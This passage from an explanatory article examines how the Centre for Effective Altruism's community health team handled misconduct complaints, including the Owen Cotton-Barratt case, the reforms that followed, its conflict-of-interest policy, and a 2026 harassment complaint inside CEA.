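The team is now closer to a funder than it was in 2022, because CEA has taken over EA Funds, which Low advises. Effective Ventures says information collected by one of its projects will in many cases stay within that project, but the team and EA Funds are now part of the same project.

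The team also uses what it knows more often than some people assume. In a comment on the EA Forum post *Closing notes on Nonlinear investigation*, one of the team's managers disputed that this was "rare" and said the team advises on a number of decisions. This should reassure anyone who fears that the team ignores reports, but it makes Linsefors's concern more pressing.

### Can the team act against the person who reports?

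In 2024, a commenter called Tiresias raised a related worry under Effective Ventures' post on the Cotton-Barratt case, *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. Tiresias asked whether the team had ever spoken negatively to outsiders about someone who had made a report. In Tiresias's hypothetical example, a man accuses someone, the caseworkers think he seems unstable, and they advise other organisations not to hire him, although nobody has complained about him.

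The team replied that it didn't want to discourage reports, and knew that people usually aren't at their best in stressful situations. But it couldn't promise never to act against someone who came to it. In many cases, two or more people have complaints about each other, and such a promise would unfairly favour whoever contacted the team first. There might also be a concern about the person unrelated to their report.

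Tiresias then asked the team to distinguish between cases where the person making a report faces credible accusations of misconduct from others and cases where caseworkers simply find that person abrasive, unreasonable and unpleasant to deal with. Tiresias also asked whether the team had acted in both kinds of case, and in what percentage of cases over the previous five years it had acted against the person reporting.

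The team's reasons justify acting in the first situation, since otherwise people could protect themselves from complaints by reporting first. They don't justify acting in the second, where the team might penalise someone for stress it says it makes allowances for. CEA could promise not to do that and still investigate other people's accusations.

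## Can the team deal with complaints about powerful people and its own employer?

Wise's best-documented failure involved Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was both her friend and a board member of her employer, the charity EV UK. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre in Oxford, and joined the charity's board in 2020, when it was called CEA UK.

### The 2021 report

In 2021 a woman told Wise about her interactions with Cotton-Barratt several years earlier, many aspects of which she had found inappropriate. At her request, Wise talked to Cotton-Barratt about his behaviour and his power over others. Wise also alerted several of his colleagues so they could intervene if they thought he was behaving that way again. Researchers he mentored received an email encouraging them to bring concerns to Wise. Cotton-Barratt apologised to the woman, who told Wise she felt relieved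 and appreciated the help. Wise later wrote a post about power dynamics that drew partly on the case.

The accused had heard the complaint, and the woman had been given the steps she asked for, but those steps mostly concerned his workplace. Wise has since said she paid too little attention to his seat on the EV UK board and to his influence over funding and careers elsewhere.

Confidentiality doesn't explain why Wise didn't tell the board. When a commenter asked in 2023 whether the woman had wanted the matter kept from the board, Wise said no, and that she didn't think they had discussed the possibility.

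Wise and Cotton-Barratt lived in different countries and were not close friends, but their families had spent time together. When Wise learned who the complaint was about, she told the woman about the friendship. They went ahead with Wise handling the case because neither could think of a better option, though the woman thought it was unhealthy for EA that people with power were so entangled. Wise had few colleagues to hand the case to. Low, who later took over most of the casework, didn't join the team until late that year.

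### The other incidents

Wise knew of four situations involving Cotton-Barratt by the end of 2022. She had heard about one from a third party before the 2021 report. She asked the woman involved if she had concerns to discuss, got no reply, and learned nearly everything she knew about it from Cotton-Barratt. She discovered another by asking a woman on a hunch. Then, a few months before February 2023, he told Wise that he had made another woman uncomfortable, and Wise didn't contact her.

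Wise had heard about one situation from a third party and asked about another on a hunch. From what she knew, neither seemed as serious on its own as the case from the 2021 report. One of the women told her that the man had apologised and things were fine. Wise now thinks the situations formed a pattern that she should have taken more seriously.

Wise's main argument for having one central place to report to was that it would make patterns easier to spot. In this case, the reports did reach one place, but the person who had to recognise the pattern was a friend of the accused, and hardly anyone else knew enough to question her judgment.

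### The TIME article and the resignation

On 3 February 2023, TIME magazine published the accounts of seven women connected to EA who described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. They partly blamed features of EA, such as its heavily male membership and the overlap between people's work, housing and relationships. One woman said an "influential figure in EA" had arranged for her to fly to the UK for a job interview, and she then found she was expected to stay in his home. She said he also made a sexual remark when she arrived.

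TIME didn't name the man, but Wise knew it was Cotton-Barratt because the woman in the article had come to her in 2021. She told the boards of EV UK and EV US the same day, without identifying the woman. Cotton-Barratt resigned from the EV UK board on 11 February. Wise later said the article made her realise she hadn't dealt with everything properly.

Wise had also spoken to TIME for the article. She said she had received roughly 20 complaints a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations, and questioned how far the movement itself was responsible. She said she wanted people who harmed others to face consequences, but added, "I also want that to be proportionate." According to the magazine, she also said that EA had no formal process for dealing with complaints, which made it hard to compare the movement with wider society.

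### What the law firm investigated

EV UK and EV US commissioned the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate Cotton-Barratt's conduct and the team's response to it. A commenter on the team's public statement, which Messinger wrote, asked why the investigation didn't cover how the team handled sexual misconduct in general. Ben West, then CEA's interim head, replied that he thought a separate outside audit of the team's processes was about 70% likely, but that earlier reviews of this kind had produced mixed results and usually no major changes.

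According to Effective Ventures, the investigators spoke to Cotton-Barratt, Wise, Ross, the philosopher Toby Ord, and several women whom Wise knew to have had relevant interactions with Cotton-Barratt. They also read messages from the time. They may therefore have missed women whose experiences Wise had never heard about.

Only the EV boards and their lawyers saw the full report, which left out the detailed interview notes to protect the women's anonymity. Ross sat on the EV US board but took no part in its decision. The boards showed a draft of their conclusions to Cotton-Barratt and the team, made minor changes in response, and published the conclusions in early 2024. The boards also warned readers to give the conclusions less weight than they would if they could see the evidence.

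The boards found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was. Several were upset by it, and some incidents happened after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate. He kept trying to contact at least one woman after she had asked him to stop. The boards banned him from EV activities for two years from his resignation and required him to complete training on sexual misconduct before returning.

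Cotton-Barratt said he was confused by the finding about repeated contact but accepted that the overall impression was broadly accurate. He called his actions "wrong and harmful" and said it was fair to expect him to have known better.

### What the boards found about the team

Effective Ventures concluded that the team had made important mistakes that had a negative impact, but none intentionally. It found that the team had handled some of the reports about Cotton-Barratt reasonably, but not others. The boards considered firing or suspending team members and decided that neither the intent nor the impact justified it.

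Most of their criticism concerned missing rules and oversight. The team had no formal way to make Wise hand over a case about a friend, and no clear policy on when to tell the boards about a problem. Her decisions were subject to few checks, and her manager, Ross, had only partial information. The boards also thought the team should have tried harder to get more information from at least one of the women, given the possible pattern and Cotton-Barratt's standing in EA.

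The boards had no clear evidence that friendship had unduly biased Wise in his favour, but they thought that even the appearance of bias had damaged the credibility of her work. Having no clear evidence of undue bias is weaker than finding that there was none, and readers can't check the boards' conclusion without the report.

Wise apologised in a comment under the Effective Ventures post and listed what she wished she had done:

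- asked the women if she could get a second opinion from a colleague or hand over the case
- contacted the woman Cotton-Barratt said he had made uncomfortable, to hear her side if she was willing
- told him more clearly what he needed to change
- raised her concerns with people at CEA and EV earlier and more clearly, including the problem of his board seat

She could have done all of these without a written policy. Still, several commenters blamed the system more than Wise. One argued that EA should never have let something this important depend on a single person. There is good evidence for that view. Ord was on the EV UK board when Wise told him about the 2021 report, but she approached him as a colleague of Cotton-Barratt's at FHI and doesn't remember whether or how much they discussed the board. Ross also knew part of the story. A rule requiring Wise to report complaints about board members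 could have got the information to the full board in 2021.

### How casework has changed

Messinger oversaw an internal review alongside the law firm's investigation. The team spent dozens of hours on it and consulted seven professionals from fields such as HR and law, as well as two people in EA with some relevant experience. Many of the resulting changes correspond to a particular failure in the Cotton-Barratt case:

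| What went wrong | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Wise made most decisions alone | More than one person sees most cases, especially those about powerful people |
| She kept a case about a friend | Caseworkers hand over cases more readily when they have a personal tie |
| She didn't contact one of the women | The team is quicker to approach people for more information |
| The full boards didn't know | The team involves boards, lawyers and HR departments more often |
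| Cotton-Barratt needed clearer feedback | Caseworkers are more explicit, and don't assume that someone has understood |

The team also began building a system that automatically flags when different caseworkers receive complaints about the same person. It wouldn't have made much difference here, because Wise already knew about all four situations. Staff now get automatic reminders to review old cases, and caseworkers meet monthly to check that they are following the new practices.

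Wise thinks the most important change is getting advice from other caseworkers. She said the team had deferred too much to individual judgment. In one difficult case, she and a colleague each wrote down their questions and proposals separately before agreeing on what to do. This takes longer, but one person's view of the accused is less likely to decide the outcome.

Someone asked what would have helped the team notice the problem before such a serious failure. Wise answered that checking important cases with colleagues and managers had been useful in various situations. She gave no example of a mistake this had prevented, though it would be hard to give one without revealing a confidential case.

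Confidentiality also limits the reform. A person can still ask a caseworker not to share identifying details with the rest of the team, and people may be most likely to ask for this when the accused is powerful. Messinger acknowledged that confidentiality may limit how many caseworkers can work on a case.

### The conflict-of-interest policy

The Centre for Effective Altruism separates personal conflicts of interest from institutional ones. A caseworker has a personal conflict if the accused is a close friend, a housemate, a current or former romantic or sexual partner, or someone who has funded them as an individual. It may also count as a conflict if the caseworker's serious partner or close family has one of these ties to the accused. When there is a conflict, the team tries to give the case to another member. People can also choose which team member to contact and ask that a particular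 member not be involved.

Wise said she and Cotton-Barratt were not close friends, so the published definition may not have covered their relationship. Messinger said the team would now give the same case to someone else, which suggests that it applies a stricter standard than the definition requires.

Cotton-Barratt's board seat would clearly create an institutional conflict under the current policy, which covers EV's board members and chief executives, anyone above the team in its chain of reporting, and anyone who controls a major funder's money for the team's work. Passing the case to a colleague doesn't solve the problem, because the whole team depends on the same people. Under the policy, caseworkers should instead talk to CEA's leadership or legal team about alternatives, such as paying for an outside second opinion.

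This could work for a complaint about a funder. But if the complaint is about CEA's own chief executive, the team may have to ask that person's subordinates or lawyers how to handle it.

Finding someone independent is also difficult. Messinger said in early 2024 that the team planned to ask a person outside EV for a view on such cases, but that a suitable person might not always be willing. A year earlier, Messinger had named three volunteers outside CEA whom people could talk to about the Cotton-Barratt case, but one worked for another EV project and another was paid through a CEA grant.

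In the same discussion, someone suggested supporting a separate group of contact people. Messinger saw some merit in this, but worried that two teams would find it harder to spot patterns, and that her team would have to vouch for people whose work it couldn't observe. She said that if her team found someone with the right skills, it would want to hire them.

A commenter replied that the argument for a separate team was strongest when the accused was a friend of everyone on the existing team or was in its chain of command. Messinger's objections are weaker in those cases, because such cases are rare and an outsider would replace people who shouldn't judge the complaint anyway.

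### Does the team give people a false sense of safety?

Ben Pace criticized the team more broadly in *Closing notes on Nonlinear investigation*, after spending about 320 hours over six months investigating former employees' complaints about Nonlinear, whose leaders disputed them. He concluded that the team was more like "an institutionalized whisper network" than the police. In his view, people gave it sensitive information that it mostly couldn't use, and when it did use it, nobody outside could inspect the procedure or hold the team to account.

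Pace thought many people in EA felt safer because the team existed and mistakenly hoped it would pursue justice for them. He wrote that the world would probably be better if the team disbanded and everyone understood that they had little institutional protection from bullies.

Four people would give him useful information only if he promised not to share it with the team. Some of them expected that sharing information would make it harder to get funding. Four people are too few to show how common this fear is, but the team won't hear from people like them if it asks only those who already use its services.

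Chana Messinger replied on the team's behalf that it had never claimed its mission was to pursue justice. She said protecting people from bullies was sometimes part of its work, but not the main goal. She didn't think the risk of false security outweighed the team's benefits. She also rejected Pace's claim that the team rarely used the information it had.

Her reply answers the charge that the team does little, but not the charge that nobody can inspect how it works. She agreed that the team rarely publishes its findings, and defended this partly on the grounds that public write-ups take so much time. Messinger also said the team could re-examine a decision in some circumstances, and invited people to send complaints to her or to CEA's interim head, both of whom were inside CEA.

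Pace's experience supports her point about time. He had no plans to investigate anyone else, though he guessed that funding of about $800,000 a year for his organisation, Lightcone, would make it worthwhile for someone there to do this work full-time. Independent investigation of serious cases is possible, but few people want to do it and it needs funding.

Some commenters on *Closing notes on Nonlinear investigation* thought disbanding the team would be a mistake. One, who did therapy and mediation in the community, said the team made much of that work easier without anyone knowing. Another pointed out that the public is more likely to hear about cases the team handles badly, since handling one well often means keeping it quiet. That is a good reason not to judge the team only by its scandals, but it also leaves outsiders with little evidence of its successes.

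### When the problem was inside CEA

The limits on the team's independence came up again in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Fran, 2026). Fran, a former member of CEA's events team, wrote that in November 2024 a colleague had circulated a document containing intimate information about her without her consent. He sent it to HR, Robinson and three other people, and at least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 employees eventually had access to it.

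Fran found out only because one recipient told her informally. She contacted the community health team. As she understands it, the team tried to step in, but CEA said the team shouldn't get involved in an HR issue. Her partner wrote in a comment on *CEA's response to sexual harassment* that the team had first arranged for Fran and the man to work in separate rooms. Fran's criticism is of CEA's management, and she doesn't name anyone on the team or mention Wise playing any part.

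The team is not CEA's HR department, and an employer has good reasons to avoid having two groups investigate the same complaint. But in this case HR and the chief executive had received the document and failed to act on it, and CEA's lawyers also had it. The conflict-of-interest policy would therefore have sent the team back to people already involved, and it gives no guidance on what a caseworker should do if those people tell the team to stay out.

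Fran says CEA took no steps to protect her for about nine months after her colleague sent the document. She complained to the legal team in August 2025, and her team's director pushed for an external review. CEA's lawyers conducted the interviews, and an outside lawyer concluded that the incident was harassment. CEA proposed a no-contact order but would still invite both employees to the same events. Fran resigned and appealed to the board.

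The board appointed a second investigator, who found that the conduct was sexual harassment under the UK's Equality Act 2010 and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. In a later comment, Fran said that managers had failed to recognise the harassment, and that the investigator saw no evidence they had believed it was taking place and ignored it.

By the time the appeal ended, the man had left CEA, and CEA had hired an experienced HR manager. Fran accepted a settlement that left her free to speak publicly. She doesn't know whether CEA changed its response because of the investigator's findings or because she had told the board she would write about what happened.

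CEA had already updated its anti-harassment policy after the Cotton-Barratt case, and Fran doubted that another policy would fix the problem. The people who were supposed to receive reports of harassment had the document. She also wrote that many women in EA had told her about harassment they hadn't reported to the community health team.

Robinson apologised publicly on 3 March 2026. He said he and others at CEA had caused Fran real harm through what they did and failed to do, and that CEA should have investigated without waiting for her to complain. He explained that staff had concentrated on the complaints the man was making about a colleague's behaviour and been too focused on following a standard HR process. Fran replied the same day that this seemed impossible, since so many people had seen the document. In his statement, Robinson did not mention the community health team or explain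 why CEA had told it to leave the matter to HR.
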